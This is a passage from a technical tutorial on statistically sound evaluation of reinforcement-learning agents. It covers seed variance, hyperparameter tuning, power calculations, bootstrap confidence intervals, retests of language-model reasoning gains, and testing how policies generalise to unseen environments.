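| Large | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

Separate tuning gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, and the best single setting gives 0.70, so the sensitivity is 0.15. A company that expands to new buildings like these two without retuning would lose about this much.

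Adkins and colleagues tested PPO and several variants on five simulated robots, using 625 combinations of settings and more than 4.3 million training runs. The variants rescale some of the numbers PPO learns from, which many engineers expect to make tuning easier. All three ways of rescaling the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average, raised the score after tuning. But they also made performance more sensitive to the settings, and for two of them sensitivity rose by more than the score did. Some of the apparent progress may therefore depend on careful tuning.

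The study probably understates how unstable the algorithms are, because Adkins and colleagues excluded any setting for which more than 10% of runs diverged and averaged only the runs that didn't diverge. Their measure also depends on the choice of tasks. Adding easy tasks that every setting can solve would make an algorithm look less sensitive.

A second measure counts how many hyperparameters an engineer has to tune for each task to get 95% of the fully tuned score. Two algorithms can be equally sensitive overall even if one requires tuning only one hyperparameter and the other requires tuning many. For some of the PPO variants, tuning three of the four hyperparameters was enough.

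Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, compared how much scores varied across settings and across seeds for 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Scores varied more across settings in 92% of combinations, or 83% without outliers, but the two kinds of variation were similar among the best quarter of settings. An engineer with a small budget might therefore start by trying more settings, then repeat the most promising ones with several seeds. All these policies learned from fixed recordings. Agents that collect their own experience may vary more between seeds, because early differences change the data they later learn from.

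### When only the best run will be used

A warehouse operator could object that the spread between runs doesn't matter. Seven of the ten policies score about 900, and nobody would install the other three. When training takes place in a simulator and costs little, this objection is largely correct. If 30% of runs fail independently, four runs have a 99% chance of producing at least one success:

1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.99

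The operator then needs three extra training runs because of the spread. If 70% of runs failed, the same assurance would take 13 runs. An operator who retrains the robot every month would need the extra runs every month and would also have to test each new policy. When a single run is very expensive, as with large language models, repeating it several times may not be feasible.

The best run's score is also likely to be too high, for the same reason as the best checkpoint's. The policy that scored 915 may be no better than the other six successful ones. Best scores can vary widely even with careful testing. In Nagarajan and colleagues' *Breakout* experiment, the runs that differed only in their batches of experience had a relative standard deviation of 6.7% for final scores, but 21.5% for the best score each run reached. This was mainly because one run's best score was over 200, while the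 group's average best score was 153.

Choosing the best run offers little protection if the agent keeps learning after installation, because nobody has tested the policy that will drive the robot next month. The operator therefore needs to know how far the score can fall during training. A fall from 75 to 50, as in run X, would mean 25 fewer points per delivery, or 5,000 fewer a day at 200 deliveries.

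The operator can limit the damage by saving the old policy and restoring it when the average return drops. Smaller drops take longer to detect. If individual returns have a standard deviation of 30, the average of 25 deliveries has a standard error of 6, so a drop of 25 points would be obvious within a few hours. A drop of 5 points would take 625 deliveries, or about three days, to become equally clear.

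## Comparing agents from a small number of runs

When an algorithm's results vary widely between runs, a few lucky runs can make it look better than an equally good algorithm. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two sets of five training runs on HalfCheetah, both from the same implementation of DDPG, an algorithm for robot control. A standard test found a significant difference between the two sets, with a p-value of 0.031, meaning that luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time.

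To decide whether one algorithm beats another, a researcher should:

1. state the claim, including the tasks, the amount of training and the smallest difference that matters;
2. tune both algorithms with the same effort;
3. choose the tasks before seeing any results;
4. calculate how many training runs to do;
5. estimate the difference, with a confidence interval;
6. show the results for each task as well as the overall summary.

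Suppose the warehouse engineers want to compare a new training algorithm with their old one. They could test whether, after 5 million training steps, the new algorithm's policies have a higher mean return in this building, whereas "the new algorithm is better" is too vague to test. They might add that a gain of less than 5 points, or five seconds per delivery, wouldn't justify switching.

### Tuning both algorithms equally

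Researchers usually spend months adjusting their own algorithm and much less time on its rivals. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, a new agent appears much better than DQN on LunarLander, but the DQN settings came from another task, and DQN did much better after retuning. Castro recounts a similar case in published research. SimPLe's developers reported that their algorithm beat Rainbow at learning Atari games from little data, but other researchers then tuned Rainbow properly and found that it was significantly stronger.

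At a minimum, both algorithms should be tuned over the same number of hyperparameter combinations. For example, if engineers try six values of one algorithm's only hyperparameter, they could tune a rival with two hyperparameters by combining three values of one with two values of the other. Trying more combinations gives an algorithm more chances of a lucky high score, just as choosing from more checkpoints does. The final comparison should therefore use new seeds.

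This two-stage method can still pick the wrong settings if the tuning runs are few and noisy, and the final confidence interval won't reflect that risk. Patterson and colleagues suggest resampling the tuning runs many times and choosing the best settings each time, to see how much the outcome varies. The best score in each resample is still biased upwards, so the final evaluation still needs new seeds.

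### Choosing the tasks

Suppose the engineers train both algorithms five times in each of four buildings and get the normalised scores below. To keep the arithmetic simple, each algorithm gets the same score in all five of its runs in a building.

| Algorithm | Building 1 | Building 2 | Building 3 | Building 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| New | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |

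The old algorithm has the higher mean over all four buildings. If the engineers had tested only the first three, the new one would have had the higher mean, 0.80 to 0.65.

Castro's comparison of DQN and Rainbow used five training runs per game, and the ranking also depended on which Atari games were included. Researchers often test on a subset to save computing time, and they don't all choose the same one. Castro recommends tuning on one set of games and comparing algorithms on another, a practice that has become less common. Other researchers have proposed standard sets of five or ten games, chosen statistically so that algorithms tend to rank as they do on the full collection.

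Averaging with equal weights is also a choice. Jordan and colleagues tested an alternative in which an imaginary opponent sets the weights, so that no algorithm can come first merely because the weights suit it. This makes the results less certain. Scores generally lie between 0 and 1, and with 100 runs per algorithm and task, the average confidence interval was 0.183 wide, compared with 0.150 for equal weights.

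### Calculating the number of runs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. Suppose that returns vary across training runs with a standard deviation of σ for both algorithms, and that each algorithm gets n runs. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

σ·√(2/n)

A test at the 5% level reports a difference if the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference, δ, were exactly that large, luck would push the measured gap below the threshold half the time. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, δ must be another 0.84 standard errors higher:

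δ = (1.96 + 0.84)·σ·√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·(σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7·(σ/δ)²

If σ is 10 points and the engineers want to detect a gain of 5 points, or half a standard deviation, they need 15.7 × 4 ≈ 63 runs per algorithm. Detecting a gain half as large would take four times as many runs.

The simulations in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) agree with the formula. The test detected a difference of half a standard deviation 9% of the time with five runs, a common number in published papers, 69% of the time with 50 runs and 94% with 100. Five runs are nearly enough for a difference of two standard deviations, which the test detected 77% of the time.

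Small experiments also exaggerate the differences they detect. With five runs per algorithm and a standard deviation of 10, the measured gap has to be at least about 15 points to be significant. If the true gain is 5 points, a significant result will typically overstate it by a factor of three or more.

The calculation requires an estimate of σ, which usually comes from a pilot study. In their 2018 guide, Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that explores by adding noise to its network's weights. Five pilot runs of each gave mean returns of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. They calculated that a test with five runs of each would miss a true difference of this size 51% of the time, and one with ten runs of each would miss it 19% of the time. With ten runs of each, the test found a clear difference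 (p = 0.0037).

Small pilots tend to underestimate the standard deviation. In one of their examples, a large but plausible error reduces the recommended number of runs from 17 to 7. They advise using at least 20 runs in the pilot, then doing more runs than the formula gives. It's also safer to calculate with the smallest difference that matters than with the difference measured in the pilot, which may be largely due to luck.

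Making several comparisons requires still more runs. If the engineers compare five new algorithms with the old one, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 25%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so the engineers would test each at the 1% level. They would then need 94 runs per algorithm instead of 63.

### Estimating the difference

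Many papers show a separate confidence interval for each algorithm, and readers check whether the intervals overlap. This check can miss a real difference. Suppose the two means are 60 and 63, each with a standard error of 1. Their 95% intervals overlap between about 61 and 62. But the standard error of the difference is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4, so the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.2 to 5.8, which excludes zero.

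An interval for the difference also shows whether the gain is large enough to matter. If it runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points, the new algorithm is probably better, but the gain may be far below the 5 points needed to justify switching. If it runs from −10 to 20, the experiment was too small to show which algorithm is better, and it would be wrong to conclude that they perform equally well.

For a single task, Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two algorithms to have different standard deviations. When one algorithm's scores were heavily skewed, the test gave false alarms about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%, so they suggest a stricter significance threshold, such as 1%. A rank-based test, which is usually recommended for irregular data, sometimes did much worse.

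Pairing the runs can make the interval narrower. Patterson and colleagues recommend giving both algorithms the same environment seed, so that they face the same start positions, and analysing the difference within each pair. If the two results in a pair have a correlation of 0.5, the engineers need 32 pairs instead of 63 runs of each algorithm. The environment must have its own random number generator, because otherwise agents with the same seed can face different conditions, as they did in the charging benchmark. Pairing helps only if the shared conditions affect both algorithms in similar ways. Colas and colleagues assume that runs are unpaired.

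### Combining results from several tasks

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend several tools for experiments with many tasks and few runs. The stratified bootstrap produces a confidence interval for any overall score:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as the experiment had, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
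2. Calculate the overall score from the runs drawn for all the tasks.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results.

"Stratified" means resampling runs separately within each task, so every task keeps its share of the runs. To compare two algorithms, an evaluator can resample both and calculate the difference each time. The interval reflects only uncertainty about the training runs. It treats the tasks as fixed, so it doesn't show how the ranking might change with other tasks.

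The bootstrap makes few assumptions, but it can't reproduce a failure that never occurred in the experiment. It also underestimates variation when there are few runs. For an average, the bootstrap variance is on average (N − 1)/N times the true variance, where N is the number of runs per task. With three runs, this makes the interval about 18% too narrow, and adding tasks doesn't correct it.

A performance profile is a graph of the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. In the example with four buildings, all of the old algorithm's runs score above 0.5 but none score above 0.7, while 75% of the new algorithm's runs score above both. When one curve is higher everywhere, that algorithm is better by any reasonable summary. Usually the curves cross, as they do in this example. On Atari, the algorithm IQN had more runs than Rainbow above twice the human score but fewer above lower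 thresholds.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of the other on a randomly chosen task. For each task, an evaluator compares every run of the new algorithm with every run of the old one and calculates the share of wins, counting ties as half. The evaluator then averages these shares over all tasks. For the robot, the result is 75% because the new algorithm wins in three of the four buildings, even though its mean is lower. The measure does not reflect the size of each win. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of half a standard deviation gives a probability of 64%.

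### Published rankings and the runs behind them

Agarwal and colleagues showed how unreliable rankings were at the time. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with the equivalent of two to three hours of play per game. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs. They drew small batches from the 100 runs to see how much the results of such papers depended on luck.

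Results were usually summarised by taking the average score on each game, then the median of those averages across games. One group of researchers concluded that it took about 50 to 100 runs to measure this median with reasonable certainty. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For the SPR algorithm, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's lead over one of its rivals.

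Some rankings changed because researchers had scored their algorithms differently. CURL's published result came from a method that involved taking maximum scores, while other researchers reported the average at the end of training. CURL had appeared better than DER, an older algorithm. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's method, DER scored far above CURL's published result, and the full experiment gave strong evidence that DER was the better algorithm.

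They found similar problems on Procgen, a collection of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Several published improvements had only a 50–70% probability of improvement, and one algorithm had a 40–50% probability of improving on a rival that its developers claimed it had surpassed.

Jordan and colleagues later questioned whether better statistics could make up for having few runs. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small environments and treated the results as ground truth. They then simulated experiments with 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm-environment pair and checked how often the bootstrap intervals contained the true values.

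With equal weights, the intervals became reliable only at around 100 runs, though one version was reliable at 50. When the top algorithms were close, identifying the best could take hundreds or thousands of runs. Jordan and colleagues conclude that rigorous ranking often requires too many runs to be practical and that researchers should make weaker claims.

Agarwal and colleagues found that about ten runs per game were enough for good confidence intervals, but their requirement was easier to meet. They checked the intervals for one algorithm, using the median and the interquartile mean (IQM). Jordan and colleagues used the mean, which depends more on rare bad runs, and required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once. Their correction for multiple comparisons relied on very extreme percentiles, which are hard to estimate from small samples. Ten runs may therefore be adequate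 for summarising one algorithm over many games without being adequate for ranking eight algorithms.

### When to use the interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) for overall scores. A few games with extreme scores can dominate a mean, but they hardly affect the IQM when it is calculated over the pooled runs from all tasks. In their Atari comparison, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on the game *James Bond*. The IQM also has much narrower confidence intervals than the median, and evaluators can use it to detect the same improvement with far fewer runs.

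The disadvantage of the IQM is that it can leave out failures. In the warehouse example, the new algorithm failed in five of its 20 runs, and the IQM drops all five because they are the bottom quarter. The new algorithm therefore has an IQM of 0.80, compared with 0.65 for the old one, although it is useless in building 4. Jordan and colleagues prefer the mean when the goal is an algorithm that works reliably on every task. Patterson and colleagues saw rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. In one, a small share of agents learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode.

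The IQM needs fewer runs, but this helps only if it measures what the researcher wants to know. It suits collections of tasks, while a company that deploys policies without testing them needs the mean. In either case, a report can include the share of failed runs, which takes no extra training. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the average shortfall below a target score, which does reflect failures.

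### Which gains in language models survive

Training a large language model is so expensive that many papers report a single training run. If they mention several seeds, these are often evaluation seeds, which change only the answers sampled from one trained model.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested published models on mathematics problems under identical conditions. The popular AIME 2024 test has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. Running the same model on different computers changed its score by up to 8 points.

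Several of the models started as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small open model, and were then trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows their gains over that starting model. The 95% intervals are calculated here from the published averages and standard deviations over ten evaluation seeds.

| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 points (3 to 14) | 8.0 points (4 to 12) |
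| FastCuRL | 7.6 points (3 to 12) | 4.7 points (0.4 to 9) |
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 points (−4 to 9) | 0.4 points (−5 to 5) |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found robust gains across the benchmarks only for DeepScaleR. FastCuRL gained less on the newer test than on the older one, which they interpret as overfitting, though the interval for its gain on the newer test still lies just above zero. The 10–15% gains that the Open-RS developers had reported disappeared in the retest.

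Reinforcement learning worked better on models that had not already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Three methods significantly improved the base versions of Qwen2.5, another family of open models, though their gains on AIME 2024 mostly didn't carry over to AIME 2025. Open Reasoner Zero did best, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025 from 0% to 15.7%. On five of six benchmarks, it also beat the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions.

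Hochlehnert and colleagues did not repeat the training, so these results apply to particular models and can't show whether DeepScaleR's method would work as well a second time. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes retraining a model with the same data and settings but new seeds, and reports that training variance was about twice as large as the error usually quoted.

Several 2026 papers did repeat the training. Most compare a new method with GRPO, a common algorithm that has a language model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a variant called VEPO beat GRPO with all three seeds, by 1.9 to 2.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. The seeds were paired and the gains were similar, so three pairs are enough to give a fairly narrow 95% interval, from about 1.5 to 2.9 points.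 VEPO's advantage over another recent method, AEPO, was only 0.4 points on a related measure, and the interval included zero.

Other gains survived on one measure but not on another. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant called Cue-GRPO:

| Training seed | Cue-GRPO's lead, one attempt | Cue-GRPO's lead, best of 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.1 points | +3.4 points |
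| 42 | +1.0 points | +4.4 points |
| 123 | −0.5 points | +2.3 points |

The main experiment used seed 42, the most favourable of the three on both measures. A reader who saw only that run would think the new method also improved single attempts. In *QLPO* (2026), accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points, less than the variation between seeds, but the trained models' answers were 27% and 49% shorter on average, and this reduction held across seeds.

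Testing on many questions can make results from a few training runs look more convincing than they are. In *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026), a new method beat GRPO by 1.0 points with one training seed and 0.7 with another. Pooling 21,342 answers gave a p-value of 0.00027, which is good evidence that these particular trained models differ. But an interval for the gain based on the two training runs extends from about −1 to 3 points, so the evidence that the method is better is weak. The paper acknowledges that two runs can't show the distribution of results.

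Some gains are so large that seed variation is unlikely to explain them. In *dFlowGRPO* (2026), reinforcement learning raised an image generator's score on one benchmark from about 0.61 to 0.93. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training, so they varied only the evaluation seed, which changed either model's score by less than 0.04. Three training runs in *WinDOM* (2026), which trained a model to locate items on a computer screen, differed by at most 0.9 percentage points. Variation may be larger for other models and tasks, but it would have to be much larger to explain a gain of 0.32.

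### Testing why a method works

Even a reliable ranking shows only which algorithm did better on the chosen tasks. Jordan and colleagues argue that researchers should rely more on controlled experiments about how an algorithm works, which they call scientific testing. They found such experiments in 35% of the papers they surveyed.

Jordan and colleagues, for example, compared ways of exploring a small grid with four rooms. Some agents received bonuses for rarely tried actions, while others started episodes in rarely visited places. They measured how close each policy was to optimal from every position, not only the return from the usual starting point. Changing the starting places improved the policy over a larger part of the grid. None of the methods came close to the optimum everywhere, which raised a new question about the size of the learning steps.

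Patterson and colleagues suggest changing one component at a time. For example, to test a new way of storing experience, a researcher can add it to two existing algorithms and compare each with its original version. This takes two comparisons instead of a ranking of four algorithms that differ in many ways.

Some controlled experiments need only one long training run. Jordan and colleagues propose pausing the run and saving its state, replacing one component, training briefly, measuring the effect and then restoring the saved state. The result applies only to that run, but it can still show what the component does.

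In the warehouse, the engineers could investigate why the new algorithm fails in building 4. If they suspect its long aisles, they can lengthen the aisles in a simulated copy of building 1 and leave everything else unchanged. If the algorithm then fails whenever an aisle is longer than 30 metres, they can use that result when choosing an algorithm for a fifth building. They should still test the chosen algorithm there, because the new building may differ in ways they haven't thought of. Jordan and colleagues likewise would still use benchmarks to check that an idea works outside a carefully controlled experiment.

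## Testing a policy in environments it was not trained on

The warehouse company wants to install its robot in a fifth building, but all the robot's scores come from the four buildings where it trained. Researchers have often been in the same position. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that two popular benchmarks, Atari games and the simulated robots of MuJoCo, test a policy in exactly the environment where it trained. Policies trained this way often fail when the environment changes even slightly.

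### Families of environments

The context is the group of settings that distinguishes one version of an environment from another. For the warehouse robot, it includes the shelf layout, the floor's friction and the lighting. Kirk and colleagues define the context as fixed during an episode but able to change between episodes. It can affect where the robot starts, how the environment responds to its actions, what its sensors show, and what earns a reward.

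A policy's score on a set of contexts C is its expected return averaged over them, with each context c weighted by its probability:

J(π, C) = E[J(π, c)], with c drawn from C

A wheel that slips at random moments is a source of noise, while a worn motor that is weak all day is part of the context. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) tested algorithms on simulated robots with both kinds of change. They found that the algorithm with the best training return was not the best one when conditions changed after training.

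Most of this research concerns zero-shot generalisation, where the policy gets no training in the test environments. A policy with memory can still adapt during an episode. For example, a robot that skids at the first corner could take the next one more slowly.

### New samples, interpolation and extrapolation

Suppose the robot trains in two groups of simulated warehouses. One group has a dry floor (friction 1.0) and aisles 2 to 3 metres wide, except that the engineers leave out widths between 2.4 and 2.6 metres. The other has 3-metre aisles and friction between 0.5 and 1.0. The engineers could then run four kinds of test:

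| Test | Example | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| New samples | More warehouses drawn at random from the same two groups | Whether the policy memorised its training warehouses |
| Interpolation | 2.5-metre aisles, friction 1.0 | Whether it copes with values between those it has met |
| New combination | 2-metre aisles, friction 0.5 | Whether it copes with two familiar difficulties at once |
| Extrapolation | 1.5-metre aisles, friction 0.3 | Whether it copes outside its training range |

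Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along a numerical scale to be the easiest of the last three and extrapolation the hardest, especially extrapolation to a new category, such as a type of shelf the robot has never seen. They see no reason to expect standard algorithms to respond correctly to entirely new values. A robot that does well on new samples may therefore still do badly on a wet floor.

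Some benchmarks generate each level from a random seed and don't let the researcher set its features. The researcher can then choose only how many levels to train on, and can't tell from a poor test score whether, for example, narrow passages or dim colours caused it. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that combine random generation with direct control of the important settings.

### Building the split

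To test generalisation, an evaluator should:

1. list the settings that could vary in use, with a realistic range for each;
2. decide which kinds of test to run;
3. assign whole environments to training, validation or the final test;
4. use only the training and validation environments to tune the algorithm and choose a checkpoint;
5. freeze the policy and run it in the final test environments;
6. report the score in each environment as well as the average.

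Each environment should be used only for training or only for testing, because episodes in the same building share its layout. If a robot is trained on Monday's errands and tested on Tuesday's in the same building, it can do well by memorising the building. Near-copies, such as a warehouse before and after one shelf is moved, should also be kept in the same set.

As with checkpoints, the engineers need a new final test set if they change anything after seeing the final test results. To choose a policy for its performance outside the training range, they can include some unusual buildings in the validation set, but these must differ from the unusual buildings in the final test.

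A company with only four buildings could train a policy on three, test it on the fourth, and repeat this until each building has been used for testing once. This produces four policies, so it evaluates the training method rather than any single policy. Four results are too few to predict performance in a fifth building with much precision.

### Procgen and the number of training levels

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced Procgen, the collection of 16 games mentioned earlier, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels per game and tested them on levels drawn from the full range. With small training sets, agents scored much higher on the training levels than on new ones in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close this gap.

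In many games, the training score also rose with the number of levels once the training set was large enough. In supervised learning, by contrast, a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied set of levels works as a curriculum, in which easier levels help the agent learn the harder ones.

In another experiment, agents trained on levels in a fixed order, starting each episode on level 1 and moving on only if they succeeded. They became competent at the first several levels of most games, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned "almost nothing" about the game in general. Atari games have a similar fixed order, so a high Atari score can partly reflect a memorised route.

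These results date from 2020 and come from one algorithm, with networks that are small by current standards. Larger networks generalised better even then, so the figure of 10,000 levels does not necessarily apply to other agents. Comparing performance on training and test levels remains the standard way to detect memorisation.

### Changing only the appearance

New Procgen levels differ in both layout and appearance. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a simple running and jumping game. The agent sees the game only as an image and succeeds if it travels 490 units to the right, nearly the full length of a perfect run. Changing the picture does not affect the game's physics or rewards, so any drop in performance must come from how the policy responds to the new images.

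The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings, and the two settings in each pair differ in one visual parameter. For every pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO agents with 10 seeds. They tested each agent at regular intervals in both settings, with 128 episodes per test.

| What changed | Pairs | Success, training setting | Success, test setting | Drop in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
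| Agent's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2% |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30% |
| Colour of the ground | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 21% |
| Image filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 12% |

The filters changed properties such as brightness, contrast and hue. They cut the success rate from 0.83 to 0.11, but the distance travelled fell by only about 12%. The agents still ran most of the way but rarely reached the end. An evaluator who measured only distance would have missed most of the drop in performance.

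Success rates can also mislead. A policy that ignores the screen and always presses "right" and "jump" succeeds 59% of the time, so a 60% success rate is weak evidence that an agent is using what is on the screen. The return is more informative here because the game penalises every jump. The blind policy's return is about −5,000, while the trained agents averaged about −650 even with new filters.

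These success rates are upper estimates of how a finished policy would do. For each run, Cherepanov and colleagues took the highest score reached at any point in training, in both the training and test settings. They wanted to know whether an agent could cope with a visual change at any stage. This also avoids an arbitrary choice of checkpoint, but it uses test results to pick one, which someone installing the agent in a new setting couldn't do. They also took the maximum separately for each measure, so a run's best distance and best success rate may come from different checkpoints. Because the training and test scores are both maxima, the measured drop between them could be too large or too small.

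Agents handled new backgrounds better when they had trained on several. When agents trained only on a black background were tested on purple, lime and indigo ones, their success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.01. For agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds, it fell only from 0.80 to 0.65 on the same three new colours. Agents trained with three photographs as backgrounds did equally well with a fourth.

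Altering the training images was less reliable. On eight of the hardest pairs, the researchers also trained agents with coloured patches pasted over parts of the image. These agents succeeded every time in the training setting and did better in the test setting on seven of the eight pairs. With seven objects that looked like the agent, test success rose from 0.06 to 0.34, but with a large shift in hue it rose only from 0.01 to 0.03.

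The ranking of visual changes may not apply to other agents or tasks. Cherepanov and colleagues selected the pairs after a pilot study with the same PPO agent, and the ground-colour result comes from one pair.

### Racing cars the policy has never driven

A change in how an environment responds to actions can be harder to notice than a change in its appearance. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) studied changes in response using the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their mass, size, engine type and other features were, then trained policies on the most typical 80% and tested them on the most unusual 20%. They chose checkpoints using only settings from the training range.

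The SPARC method trains a policy to infer the car's characteristics from its last 50 observations and actions. The researchers compared this policy with several others, including one that receives only the current observation and one that receives the car's true specifications. The table shows the share of cars that completed a lap, averaged over three training runs.

| Track | Policy | Training cars | Unseen cars |
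|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley | Current observation only | 100% | 95.2% |
| | SPARC | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| | True specifications | 100% | 90.9% |
| Nürburgring | Current observation only | 95.9% | 81.9% |
| | SPARC | 95.9% | 89.0% |
| | True specifications | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| Catalunya Rallycross | Current observation only | 100% | 100% |
| | SPARC | 100% | 100% |
| | True specifications | 100% | 85.3% |

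On the Nürburgring, SPARC and the policy that sees only the current observation did equally well with training cars, but SPARC completed laps with 7 percentage points more of the unseen cars. Testing only with training cars would not have shown this difference. The policy given the true specifications did at least as well as the others with training cars, but it had the lowest completion rate with unseen cars on two of the three tracks. This may be because it learned responses to particular specifications and applied them badly to unfamiliar ones.

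Grooten and colleagues also divided each lap time by that of the game's built-in driver, so lower is better, and assigned a ratio of 2.0 to any car that failed to finish. On Grand Valley, SPARC's average ratio with unseen cars was 1.049, compared with 1.064 for the policy given only the current observation. Without the unfinished laps, the order reverses, with SPARC at about 1.030 and the other policy at about 1.016. SPARC's advantage therefore comes from finishing laps with more cars, and it depends on the size of the penalty for an unfinished lap. Excluding failures would not be fair either, because the cars that one policy fails to finish with are probably slow or difficult.

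In a more controlled test, the researchers trained policies on a single car while varying its engine power and mass between 75% and 125% of their normal values. They then tested the policies on a grid of combinations from 50% to 150%. Outside the training range, SPARC finished in 99.9% of settings. RMA, an earlier method that also infers the car's characteristics, finished in 99.2% and struggled mainly with light, powerful cars. Unlike an average over all settings, a grid shows where a policy stops working.

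### Why the gap alone misleads

The generalisation gap is the score on training environments minus the score on unseen ones:

gap = J(π, C_train) − J(π, C_test)

A small gap sounds good, but consider two policies with these success rates:

| | Training buildings | Unseen buildings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Policy Q | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

Policy P has the larger gap but is better in both kinds of building. The robot that never leaves the dock has a gap of zero, since it scores −120 everywhere. Cobbe and colleagues similarly noticed that the gap in some Procgen games was small only because agents did badly on all levels.

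Reducing the gap can make a policy worse. In *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared ways of choosing which Procgen levels to train on. One method favoured levels that the agent's network could not easily tell apart, to discourage memorisation. It reduced the gap the most, but the loss in training performance outweighed this benefit. They note that destroying all the information in the training data would guarantee a gap of zero, because the agent would perform equally badly on training levels and new ones.

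The gap also depends on how hard the test environments are. If the unseen buildings have longer routes, even a perfect policy will earn less reward. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for heating and cooling control, accounts for this by training a specialist policy for each of 100 test houses and comparing general policies with the specialists. If the specialist also does badly in a house, the house is probably difficult. If only the general policy does badly, it has failed to generalise.

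The score on unseen environments should therefore come first in a report, with the training score and the gap next to it. Kirk and colleagues suggest using the gap to choose between policies when their test scores are similar, or when a user cares more about predictable performance than the highest average. The gap can also guide further work. Policy Q needs to learn the task better, while policy P would probably benefit from training in more varied buildings.

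### How many test environments are enough

Suppose an evaluator tests policy P in 20 simulated buildings with 100 episodes each and finds an average success rate of 0.70. It is tempting to treat this as 2,000 independent tests, which would give a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000) ≈ 0.010

But the episodes in one building share its layout, so extra episodes cannot replace extra buildings, just as extra rollouts cannot replace extra training runs. The earlier variance formula applies, with buildings in place of training runs. Suppose the true success rates of the buildings vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the variance between buildings is 0.04. The total variance of a single pass-or-fail result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which leaves an average of 0.17 for the variation between episodes in the same building. The standard error is then

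√(0.04 / 20 + 0.17 / 2,000) ≈ 0.046

The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.80, more than four times as wide as the calculation for 2,000 independent tests would suggest. Extra episodes barely help:

| Buildings | Episodes per building | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.053 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.046 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 0.045 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.017 |
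| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.010 |

If buildings are easy to generate, it is better to test the agent in many of them, a few times each. One episode per building gives the most precise average, but several are needed to identify the buildings where the agent performs poorly.

Training with more seeds doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test buildings. If ten policies all face the same 20 buildings, an unusually easy set will raise all ten scores. An evaluator comparing two policies can pair their results by building, just as with seeds. A bootstrap should resample whole buildings, because resampling individual episodes would treat episodes from the same building as independent.

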